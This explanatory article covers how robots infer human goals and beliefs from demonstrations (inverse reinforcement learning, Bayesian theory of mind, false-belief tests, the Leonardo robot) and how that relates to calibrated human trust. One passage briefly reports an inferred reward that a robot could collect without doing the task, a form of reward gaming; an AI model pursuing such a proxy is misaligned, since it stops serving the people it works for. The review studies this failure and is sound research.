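# How robots infer human goals and beliefs, and what this does to human trust

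## Learning from demonstration, theory of mind and calibrated trust

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods by which a robot learns a skill or a goal from examples of a person doing the task. The person may guide the robot's arm by hand, steer it with a controller, or do the task in front of its cameras. Some robots reproduce the actions they record, while others use them to infer what the person wants, and a few also estimate what the person believes about the surroundings. Psychologists call the human ability to infer what others want and believe theory of mind, and roboticists have borrowed the name and some of the laboratory tests.

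Designers often expect people to trust a robot more, and with better reason, if it infers their goals and beliefs. In doing so, they conflate four things: what the software computes, how the robot appears to the people around it, how much those people say they trust it, and whether they follow it at the right moments.

### Copying an action and inferring a goal

Suppose Ana steers a robot's arm to move wet mugs from the sink to a drying rack on the left. The robot records thirty of these episodes. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of learning from demonstration, turns the recordings into pairs, each matching a sensor reading with the action Ana chose at that moment. A learning algorithm then adjusts a policy, a function from situations to actions, until its outputs differ as little as possible from her choices. This is supervised learning, and according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement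 and Imitation Learning* (2025), it assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally.

The next morning the rack stands on the right. The cloned policy may well lower the mug onto bare counter, because in every recording the arm moved left when it held a mug. In the terms of *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the policy has learned a correlation between situations and actions without learning why the actions are desirable. Small errors also add up. A slight slip can take the arm to a position that appears in none of the recordings, where the policy has nothing to copy. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes one remedy, in which the robot acts, the expert gives the right action for the positions it actually reaches, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged set.

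Copying is still widely used. OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, adapts to new tasks by fitting demonstrated actions. According to the survey, it needs between 10 and 150 demonstrations to do this on one common type of arm.

Alternatively, the robot can look for the goal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each step, and searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour a good choice. For Ana's mugs, the candidates include "mugs end up left of the sink", "mugs end up on the rack" and "the sink ends up empty". If the robot infers that the goal is to put mugs on the rack, it can plan a movement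 to the right that Ana never showed it.

Thirty demonstrations with the rack in one place fit all of these candidates equally well, though, and one demonstration with the rack moved would do more to tell them apart than thirty more with it in the same place. Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviours equally good. The methods therefore need assumptions about people. A common one, called noisily rational choice or Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Under this assumption, one clumsy movement is weak evidence about what Ana wants, so a robot need not conclude that she meant to drop the mug. Inverse planning extends the idea by inferring which goals and beliefs would have led a planner to the actions that the robot observed.

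A robot can infer a goal from demonstrations that would not accomplish the task if copied. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) received only gestures that reached toward the goal and never picked up or placed anything. On a scale of closeness to the goal, it scored 0.82, against 0.90 for a system trained on the true reward. Every imitation method scored zero or less, because copying the gestures does not move the object. But where its training data did not cover the places a robot might go, the inference method sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could collect without doing the task. Unlike poor imitation, which tends to make a robot fumble, this error may lead it to pursue the wrong goal competently.

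### False belief and the Sally-Anne test

Ana opens the upper cupboard to get the coffee, but her flatmate moved it to a drawer while she was out. A robot that infers her goal from her actions, and assumes she knows where everything is, will conclude that she wants something else from that cupboard, perhaps the tea. To avoid this mistake, its software has to allow for false beliefs, such as Ana's belief that the coffee is still in the cupboard.

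*A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) defines theory of mind as the ability, which people develop in childhood, to infer mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The best-known test uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket. A child who points to the box has answered from their own knowledge of where the marble is. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, so that forgetting is not mistaken for a failure to understand belief. Most children pass from about the age of four.

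Hellou and colleagues describe a version of the false-belief test for two small humanoid robots. A toy ladybird lies in a yellow box. One robot wears a blindfold while an experimenter moves the ladybird to a green box, and the other robot then has to say where the ladybird is and where the first robot thinks it is. The blindfold is opaque in some trials and transparent in others. The transparent trials matter most, because a program that always gave the old location as the first robot's belief would be right when the blindfold was opaque but wrong when it was transparent.

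This reasoning can be modelled with only three variables: the state of the world, whether the other agent could see it, and what that agent believes. If the agent saw the change, its belief changes to match the world; otherwise its belief stays the same. Among the early models of children's reasoning covered in the same review, one in which belief depended only on the world could not represent a false belief, while one in which belief also depended on perception could. Passing a single false-belief task is therefore modest evidence of theory of mind. The review also criticises probabilistic models of this kind for generalising poorly beyond the situations they were built for.

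A robot that estimates that Ana thinks the coffee is in the cupboard is using first-order theory of mind. Second-order theory of mind concerns what another agent thinks about one's own mind. Suppose Ana doesn't mention a hot pan because she thinks the robot has noticed it. If the robot works this out and asks about the pan, it has reasoned about what she thinks it knows. A robot that estimates how much Ana trusts its judgement does something similar.

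### Modelling a mind, appearing to, and being credited with one

People can mean three different things when they say that a robot "has a theory of mind". First, its software may contain a model of Ana, with variables for her goal and beliefs that change as she acts and affect what the robot does next. Second, the robot may only appear to have such a model because a script makes it glance at the drawer at the right moment. Third, the phrase may describe Ana's own belief that the robot has thoughts, which is called mind attribution.

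A robot's ability to predict what people will do can differ greatly from people's impression that it has a mind. A factory arm that forecasts where a worker will reach, and slows down, may not seem to anyone to have a mind, while a child may see a toy with forty recorded sentences as a friend. According to *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025), people very readily attribute thoughts, intentions and emotions to robots, which can lead them to overestimate what the robots can do. A questionnaire on whether a robot "understands me" measures that readiness and gives almost no information about the software.

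Experimenters sometimes deliberately make a robot appear to understand people. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants may believe is autonomous. This lets researchers study reactions to an ability that nobody has built yet and decide exactly when the robot makes mistakes. Because the hidden operator supplies the theory of mind, such a study can show how people respond to a robot that seems to understand them, but not that any program understands them or that its mistakes would resemble the scripted ones.

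A milder form of the same shortcut is common in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that seven used a simulated system instead of a working one.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Roboticists widely use this definition. Vulnerability belongs in it because Ana has little need to trust the robot if she inspects every mug herself.

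In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Ana may trust the robot and still wash up by hand because setting it up takes longer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people also accept advice from AI advisers despite reservations about the adviser. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, and depends on whether its abilities, reliability and safety make it sensible to trust.

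Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a machine can do, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See describe examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

The grounds for trust differ too. Lee and See sort them into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (whether its way of working suits the task) and purpose (whether its designers meant it for this use). Among people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence. A robot that responds to what Ana wants may seem to wish her well, which makes theory of mind a tempting route to trust.

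Whether trust of that moral kind makes sense for a robot is in dispute. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal. They argue that a robot that breaks a mug can disappoint people but cannot betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, and a robot has neither. They conclude that much of what robotics calls trust may really be reliance. They also accept that people often react to a robot's failures somewhat as they react to a human breach of trust. Their argument seems stronger about robots than about people, because people can place moral trust in a machine that has no morals, and researchers can measure that trust.

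Researchers usually measure stated trust with a questionnaire. Participants rate statements such as "I can rely on this robot" on a five- or seven-point scale, often before and after working with the robot. Some questionnaires have separate items for competence and for moral qualities such as sincerity. Ratings are easy to collect and measure an attitude, but a single score averages over everything the robot does.

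Measures of reliance record behaviour, such as whether a person follows a suggestion, how often they check the robot, and how soon they take over. Agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance, since the person might have made the same choice without the robot. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore used two steps, in which the participant decides alone, sees the advice, and decides again. The most informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the first decision, because they show whether people who began wrong switched to good advice and whether people who began right rejected bad advice.

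### Calibration as two rates

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. An overall trust score can match a robot's overall reliability without capturing either property.

The gap shows in how often people follow the robot when it is right and when it is wrong. Ideally, these rates would be 100% and 0%.

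Suppose a kitchen robot inspects leftovers and advises whether to keep or throw away each box. Over 100 boxes it is right 80 times. Ana, Ben and Carla use it, and each correctly says on a questionnaire that it is right about four times in five. Each also follows its advice 80 times out of 100.

| Person | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
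|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80 | 100 |
| Ben | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 | 68 |
| Carla | 60 (75%) | 20 (100%) | 80 | 60 |

Only Ana's trust is well calibrated, although Ben and Carla look just as well calibrated because their average trust and average use match hers. Ben overrules the robot as often as he should, but at random. Carla overrules it only when it is right, perhaps because it sounds most confident when it is wrong. Ben and Carla would each do better by always following the robot, which would give 80 correct decisions.

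If the robot is right with frequency *p*, and a person follows right advice with frequency *a* and wrong advice with frequency *b*, the share of advice followed is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Many pairs of *a* and *b* give the same share. When there are two options, the share of correct decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), which depends on which advice the person follows as well as how much.

Real people can behave much like Ben. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants judge used-car prices with help from an AI system, not a robot, that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 69.5% of its advice, close to the ideal rate of 75%, but this works out at about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. They judged correctly in roughly 64% of cases, eleven points below what they would have achieved by accepting everything.

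### From better inference to well-placed reliance

The argument for giving robots a theory of mind usually has three steps. Robots that make better inferences about people will behave better, people who see this behaviour will understand the robots more accurately, and they will then rely on them when they should. Mazzola and colleagues defend a version of this argument in a position paper, proposing that robots which can interpret people and also make their own workings clear will earn "justified trust". The hypothesis is reasonable, but each step needs its own evidence.

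When experimenters already know a person's goal or belief, they can test a robot's inference by comparing its estimate with what they know. Testing whether good estimates improve the robot's behaviour requires a separate comparison of the same robot with and without them, because a robot may know that Ana wants a clean mug and still drop it. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that a robot washing a cup needs some independent way to establish that the cup is clean, even when every motion succeeds.

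The link from the robot's behaviour to an accurate picture of the robot looks the most fragile. If the robot once hands Ana the coffee from the drawer, she may decide that it keeps track of everything in the kitchen, when it only happened to have the drawer in view. Mazzola and colleagues warn that a robot's social abilities can cause blind trust without transparency. A direct test would be to have people predict what the robot will do in new situations, including ones where it will fail.

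People may have an accurate general picture of a robot and still rely on it poorly. Ben knew the robot's error rate but could not tell which boxes it had got wrong. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the separate assessments behind the advice, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. These participants followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.2%, up from 58.1%). A trust questionnaire could have recorded this overall increase as an improvement.

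## The food-truck experiment: inferring goals and beliefs from a path

A student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought he would find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

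*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a computer model that reaches the same conclusion by inverse planning, and compares the model's judgements with people's. It builds on *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) and the conference paper *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), which extended the approach to infer beliefs as well as desires.

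In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations in which a triangle represented the student and the area he could see was marked. After each animation, participants rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far parking spot before setting off. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios by varying the trucks, buildings, starting point and path. They analysed 73, leaving out five in which the path made no sense for a rational agent.

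A triangle on a screen has no desires, so these questions have no correct answers. The experiment could show whether the model's answers match people's, but not whether either would be right about a real student.

### From a choice to a goal and a belief

The model first describes how a sensible person would act, and then reasons backwards. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs about the trucks, and heads for the best lunch he expects to get for the least walking. Each truck has a value for him, and each step has a small fixed cost. The model expresses noisily rational choice as a formula:

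*P*(*a* | *g*, *b*) = exp(β × *Q*(*a*, *g*, *b*)) / Σ exp(β × *Q*(*a*′, *g*, *b*))

The left side is the probability that a person takes action *a*, given goal *g* and belief *b*. *Q*(*a*, *g*, *b*) is the value of the action, meaning the reward minus costs that someone with that goal and belief would expect from taking it and acting sensibly afterwards. The denominator sums over every available action *a*′ so that the probabilities add up to 1. β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. An action worth one unit more than another is exp(β) times as likely. Since the denominator is the same for every action, people often shorten the formula to *P*(*a* | *g*, *b*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*a*, *g*, *b*)), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

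An observer has the opposite problem, because the action is visible and the goal and belief are not. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

*P*(*g*, *b* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *g*, *b*) × *P*(*g*, *b*)

The prior, *P*(*g*, *b*), is how plausible that pair of goal and belief was before the action. The posterior, *P*(*g*, *b* | *a*), is how plausible it is afterwards. To compute the posterior, the observer multiplies the two terms on the right for every pair, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The prior accounts for what the person saw, *o*. If their goal does not depend on *o*, the prior becomes *P*(*g*) × *P*(*b* | *o*). For a whole path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the successive actions and updates *b* whenever something new comes into view. To get the probability of each goal, the observer adds up its posterior over all beliefs.

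This explains the conclusion about the student. He would not have made the walk if he had liked Korean food best, and he would have stayed at the second truck if he had liked Lebanese food best. His path makes sense only if he preferred Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be where he found the Lebanese one.

Researchers still use these equations. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same choice rule but replaces value with the cost of the remaining plan. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) scales up the joint inference of goals and beliefs.

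### A worked example: sugar and salt

Ana keeps sugar in an opaque blue jar and salt in an opaque white one. While she is out, her flatmate swaps the contents, and the kitchen robot sees it happen. Ana comes home and reaches for the blue jar, which now holds salt.

Suppose she is equally likely to want sugar or salt, and β is 2. Reaching for the jar she believes holds what she wants has a value of 1, and reaching for the other has a value of 0. She then reaches for the jar she believes is right with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or about 0.88, and for the other with probability of about 0.12.

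A robot that infers only goals assumes Ana knows what is in the jars. Under that assumption, a person who wants salt reaches for the blue jar 88% of the time, and a person who wants sugar does so 12% of the time. When Ana reaches for the blue jar, the robot therefore concludes with 88% confidence that she wants salt, and it has no reason to intervene as she spoons the salt into her coffee.

A robot that also models beliefs takes into account that Ana was out during the swap. It might assign a 95% chance that she still believes the blue jar holds sugar and a 5% chance that her flatmate told her about the swap. The robot now has four combinations of goal and belief to consider.

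| Ana wants | She believes the blue jar holds | Probability before the reach | Chance of reaching for blue | Probability after the reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Sugar | 47.5% | 0.88 | 83.7% |
| Salt | Sugar | 47.5% | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| Sugar | Salt | 2.5% | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| Salt | Salt | 2.5% | 0.88 | 4.4% |

The two rows in which she wants sugar add up to 84%, so the same reach, with the same β, now supports the opposite conclusion. The robot therefore has a reason to tell her that the sugar is in the white jar.

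### How closely the models matched people

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives. TrueBelief assumes, like the first kitchen robot, that the student knows where every truck is. NoCost still represents the student's beliefs but treats walking as effortless. MotionHeuristic ignores mental states and predicts the ratings from cues such as movement towards a truck, using ten weights fitted to the participants' answers.

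In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. They knew that this person liked the Afghani cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that either of the first two might be closed. In one scenario, the person looks at the north spot, then the west spot, and then returns north to eat. The best explanation is that the Afghani cart is in the west but closed, the Burmese cart is in the north, and the Colombian cart is in the east, where the person never looked. The 176 online participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, as did the model.

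The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The figures are medians over 100,000 random splits of the scenarios, with each model fitted on one part and tested on the other.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
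| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief did worse on both desires and beliefs. As in the salt example, an observer who gets the belief wrong also misreads the goal. The second experiment gives stronger evidence against an explanation based on simple cues. In the first, MotionHeuristic matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. In the second, which used the hidden carts, it did much worse even with 48 fitted weights.

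The 0.91 for desires is less impressive than 73 scenarios might suggest, because it comes mostly from differences between seven types of scenario, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back". Within a type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios bore almost no relation to the differences in people's desire ratings. The belief ratings did vary within types, and the model captured part of that variation.

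Baker and colleagues also fitted β to the participants' judgements, not to how people actually behave. They point out that people may assume others act rationally in situations where others do not. A robot using this model might therefore interpret people much as a human observer would, and make some of the same mistakes.

### Learning to predict agents instead of describing them

In the food-truck model, a programmer has to specify how people see, update their beliefs and plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to get a neural network to learn this from examples. Their network, ToMnet, was trained on the movements of artificial agents in small grids and learned to predict what they would do next. One part of the network summarised an agent's past behaviour, a second summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to make the predictions.

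In a version of the Sally-Anne test, an agent saw its favourite object and then walked away to reach another target. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, while ToMnet had access to the whole grid. When a swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would head back to the object's old location, even if ToMnet had been trained without any swaps. However, ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to the agents' vision and overestimated how much distant changes would affect them.

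The agents were simple programs, and ToMnet had to train on beliefs the agents themselves reported before it could predict their beliefs explicitly. People rarely report their beliefs so completely. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, also cite tests in which standard neural networks had trouble representing false beliefs explicitly. They conclude that a learner probably needs some built-in assumptions about rational action.

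### Learning reward weights from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same choice rule, but usually looks for a set of weights instead of choosing from a short list of goals. The designer picks features φ₁ to φₖ, which are measurable properties of a situation *s* and an action *a*, such as the length of a movement. The reward is their weighted sum:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = θ₁φ₁(*s*, *a*) + … + θₖφₖ(*s*, *a*)

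The weights θ represent how much the person cares about each feature, and the robot has to estimate them. For any proposed weights, it can compute the value *Q* of each action and so the probability of everything the person did. If *D* is a set of demonstrations, made up of situations *s*ₜ and the actions *a*ₜ that the person took in them, then

*P*(*D* | θ) = Π *P*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, θ), where *P*(*a* | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*, θ))

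Π means that the probabilities of all the actions are multiplied. Many methods choose the weights that maximize this product. Bayesian methods multiply it by a prior *P*(θ) and keep a probability for every set of weights. The formula no longer includes the belief *b* because the standard version assumes, as TrueBelief does, that the person knows the situation *s*.

Suppose Ana steers the robot's arm to carry a full mug across a table where her laptop lies. Going round the laptop sometimes adds 10 cm to the route and sometimes 30 cm. She makes the short detour nine times out of ten and the long one five times out of ten. Let *m* be the penalty for each 10 cm of movement and *k* the penalty for passing over the laptop. Under the choice rule, the logarithm of the odds of a detour is β(*k* − *m*) for the short one and β(*k* − 3*m*) for the long one. Odds of nine to one have a logarithm of about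 2.2, and even odds have a logarithm of 0. With β = 1, this gives *m* = 1.1 and *k* = 3.3. Ana treats passing over the laptop as three times as bad as an extra 10 cm, and the robot can apply that to a table she never demonstrated on.

If the robot assumes β = 2 instead, both weights halve but their ratio stays at three, so it would still choose the same routes when maximizing reward.

Robots can also learn such weights from whether a person accepts or rejects their suggestions. Ho and Griffiths note that cognitive scientists tend to assume rich background knowledge and infer discrete goals and beliefs from a few actions, while engineers more often fit weights to large collections of expert behaviour.

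### Why behaviour cannot separate every goal from every belief

The robot in the salt example corrected its mistake because it knew that Ana had been out. Suppose instead that it considers her equally likely to know or not know about the swap. Her reach then leaves the probability that she wants sugar at exactly 50%. The robot learns only that she probably either wants sugar and does not know about the swap, or wants salt and knows about it. Watching her reach for the jar again would not help, because both explanations predict the same movement.

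Other evidence can separate them. If Ana is holding a cup of coffee, the robot might start with a 90% probability that she wants sugar. Her reach for the blue jar then raises the probability that she is unaware of the swap from 50% to 80%. This reverses the earlier inference, in which the robot used a likely belief to infer a goal. A physical robot that tracks beliefs must also estimate what the person could see.

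The same problem arises when the belief is about the effects of an action. If Ana hurries across a wet floor with a stack of plates, she may care a great deal about speed, or she may not realise that the floor is slippery. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a person's reward and their internal model of the world together. They found that without some restriction, an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward is high or the person's expectations are falsely optimistic. They therefore add a prior on how accurate those expectations are likely to be. This reduces the ambiguity, but the robot's answer then depends partly on an assumption made in advance.

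A robot can also prompt people to behave in more informative ways. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that updates a probability for each possible goal after every human action. In many situations, a person would act in much the same way whatever their goal, so the robot learns little by watching. It tries to steer people towards situations where different goals would lead to different actions. For Ana, that might mean placing the two jars far apart, so that the direction of her first step shows which one she is heading for, though not whether she knows what is inside.

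People's beliefs about robots also affect how they move. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 102 online participants to move a character past a virtual robot. Before each set of trials, participants learned whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed goal or chase them. Their routes gave evidence of which behavior they expected, although the inference could be noisy. With this method, a robot could use how much room someone gives it as evidence of what they expect it to do.

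### Drivers who do not fit the model

A robot that makes assumptions about how people think needs less data, but those assumptions may be wrong. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, studied this trade-off in a driving simulation. A robot car travels in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. It does best by merging left in front of a human-driven car, whose driver will make room if the robot starts to move over. Every "human" was a program, so the experimenters knew exactly how each driver made decisions.

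They compared three ways of learning to drive in this situation. The theory-of-mind method assumed that the driver was maximising a reward based on features such as avoiding collisions and making progress, and used inverse reinforcement learning to learn how much weight each feature carried. The black-box method trained a neural network to predict the driver's movements without assuming any goal. The model-free method learned what the robot should do by trial and error, without predicting the driver's movements.

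When the driver behaved exactly as the theory-of-mind method assumed, that method did far better than the others. It merged in front of the driver before seeing any examples of the two cars interacting, because its features already implied that people slow down to avoid a crash. The black-box method usually waited for the other car to pass. Because it never merged in front, it never collected examples of drivers making room, so gathering more data from its own driving did not help. It caught up only when the experimenters supplied data from an ideal driving strategy, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind method. The model-free method used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

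This test favored the theory-of-mind method, which even assumed, correctly, that the driver could see the robot's future plan. Swamy and colleagues therefore created eight drivers who broke the method's assumptions. One had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one panicked and stopped when a car came close behind, and one aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind method still started out ahead. With enough data, the black-box method caught up in most cases but did not overtake it.

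This was partly luck. The theory-of-mind method wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down. The robot planned only a short way ahead, so with an accurate prediction it would have rejected the merge. The false prediction led it to merge, which earned more reward over the whole drive. On a real road, merging because of the same mistake could cause a crash.

Swamy and colleagues warn that the two errors might combine badly in another task, and they expect black-box methods to perform better on average once they have enough suitable data. Their results also weaken the common argument that robots that understand people better will behave better. In this task, a robot with a worse prediction sometimes scored higher, so its score was poor evidence of how well it understood the driver.

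Combining the two approaches may work best. Ho and Griffiths describe research on how people choose between gambles, based on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. When trained on all the data, an unconstrained neural network predicted choices better than any existing psychological theory. A model that mixed classic theories did equally well with far less data.

### How much a wrong model of a person matters

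No robot will have a perfect model of a person, so the size of the resulting error matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested reward inference on simulated people with various biases. Their irrationality sometimes made inference easier, and wrongly modelling them as noisily rational did much more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A learner that assumes they considered both concludes that the distant reward is not much better.

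Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a person whose behaviour differs only very slightly from the human model can lead the learner to infer badly wrong weights. Their proof relies on a contrived person who deviates at exactly the actions in the data. Under a further assumption, the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the average difference between the real and assumed behaviour. The assumption is roughly that once an action loses appeal as a reward rises, it does not regain that appeal as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this assumption.

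Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers blended more of a policy copied from the players into the learner's model of them, this error shrank. Small mistakes in the model did not appear to cause large mistakes in the inferred goal. This is encouraging, but the game had only one unknown, the position of the pad.

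Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic because they set a stricter standard. They require the inferred reward to rank all possible policies in the right order, whatever the true reward. By that standard, inference that assumes noisily rational choice still works if β is wrong, as in the laptop example, but not if the model of the person is wrong in any other way. A wrong assumption about how people weigh the future, or about what they think their actions will do, can make the inference fail. Ana's false belief about the jar can lead to the second error, because she is wrong about what she will get by reaching for it.

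The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate show the limits of what can be guaranteed in general, and Hong and colleagues show that the damage can be modest under certain conditions. This still poses a problem for trust, because a robot may be unable to tell whether those conditions hold. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their result outside those conditions could produce very bad inferences without anyone noticing.

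More data does not necessarily help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, distinguishes two ways a demonstrator can differ from the robot's model. If the person is only more or less random than the robot assumes, the inferred reward changes only in scale, but if the person is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task, the inferred reward keeps a bias that no number of demonstrations removes. In the kitchen, more data can even increase the robot's confidence in a mistake. If Ana sweetens five cups from the blue jar before anyone tastes the coffee, the robot that ignores beliefs multiplies its odds in favour of salt by 7.4 each time, ending at about 22,000 to 1.

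Demonstrations may also contain no information about something that matters to the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate one for each feature, which represents how consistently the person attended to that feature. When a feature's β is close to zero, every possible weight for the feature fits the demonstrations equally well. If Ana was watching the mug and paid no attention to the laptop, her movements cannot show whether she minds hot coffee passing over it. With this method, the robot identifies such gaps and asks the person for an explanation that covers the missing feature.

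## Leonardo: learning from a teacher who cannot see everything

A teacher may leave something out of a demonstration because she can't see it. Suppose a table holds one red, one green and two blue buttons, which light up when pressed. Barriers hide the blue buttons from the teacher, who wants to show a robot how to turn all the buttons on. She turns on every button she can see and says the task is done. The robot, on the other side of the table, can see that the blue buttons are still off. "Turn on all the buttons" fits what the teacher saw, but from the robot's side that rule looks wrong, and "turn on all the buttons except the blue ones" fits better.

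In *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006) set up a scene like this for Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab with an expressive face and movable ears. They wanted ordinary people to be able to teach it. These teachers know nothing about the learning algorithm and may give demonstrations that make sense to a person but mislead the robot.

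### From Cog to Leonardo

The idea of building a robot's theory of mind from simpler social skills goes back to Cog, an earlier MIT robot with a head, torso and arms. In *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, Scassellati took these skills from two psychological models of child development. The skills included following another person's gaze and telling animate things from inanimate ones.

Cog acquired several of these skills, as Scassellati describes in *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2001). The robot could turn to look at a toy block that a person was facing. If the person's hand then moved towards the block, Cog classified the movement as an attempt to get it and reached for the block too. It could not represent what anyone believed. Scassellati left that to future work and suggested a starting rule: "if he sees what I see, then he knows what I know." At the time,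 no computer system could pass a false-belief test using real-world sensing, though Scassellati added that passing one was trivial if a programmer supplied the rules and a description of the scene.

### Two sets of beliefs

Leonardo's software applies a version of that rule to every object on the table. Its sensors produce observations such as "a red button at this position" or "a light at this position". The software extracts features such as colour and shape, groups those that seem to belong to one object, and merges them with what it recorded earlier. Breazeal and colleagues call each resulting record a belief.

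To estimate the teacher's beliefs, Leonardo runs a second copy of the same system on filtered input. If *O* is the set of the robot's observations, the second copy receives

*O*′ = {*P*(*o*) | *o* ∈ *O*, *V*(*o*) = 1}

*V*(*o*) is 1 if the teacher can see the thing observed and 0 if not. The robot treats a thing as visible if it lies within a cone extending from the teacher in the direction they are facing and is not behind a known barrier. *P* converts positions from the robot's point of view to the teacher's.

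Leonardo keeps a second copy of its beliefs to model the teacher's, and updates it only with what the teacher can see. Suppose the teacher sees a lit button, which then moves behind a barrier that blocks the teacher's view and turns off. Leonardo changes its own record to "off", but the second copy still has the button as "on", which represents the teacher's false belief. Labelling each object "visible" or "not visible" would be simpler, but it would not record what the teacher last saw.

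The learning system also runs twice, once on each set of beliefs. It compares the table before and after the demonstration and lists rules that could explain the changes. It then scores each rule by the share of demonstrations that fit it, with a prior that favours specific rules over general ones. So after seeing the teacher press the green button, Leonardo started with the rule "press this green button". It tried this and looked back at the teacher, who said "Not quite" and gave a second demonstration.

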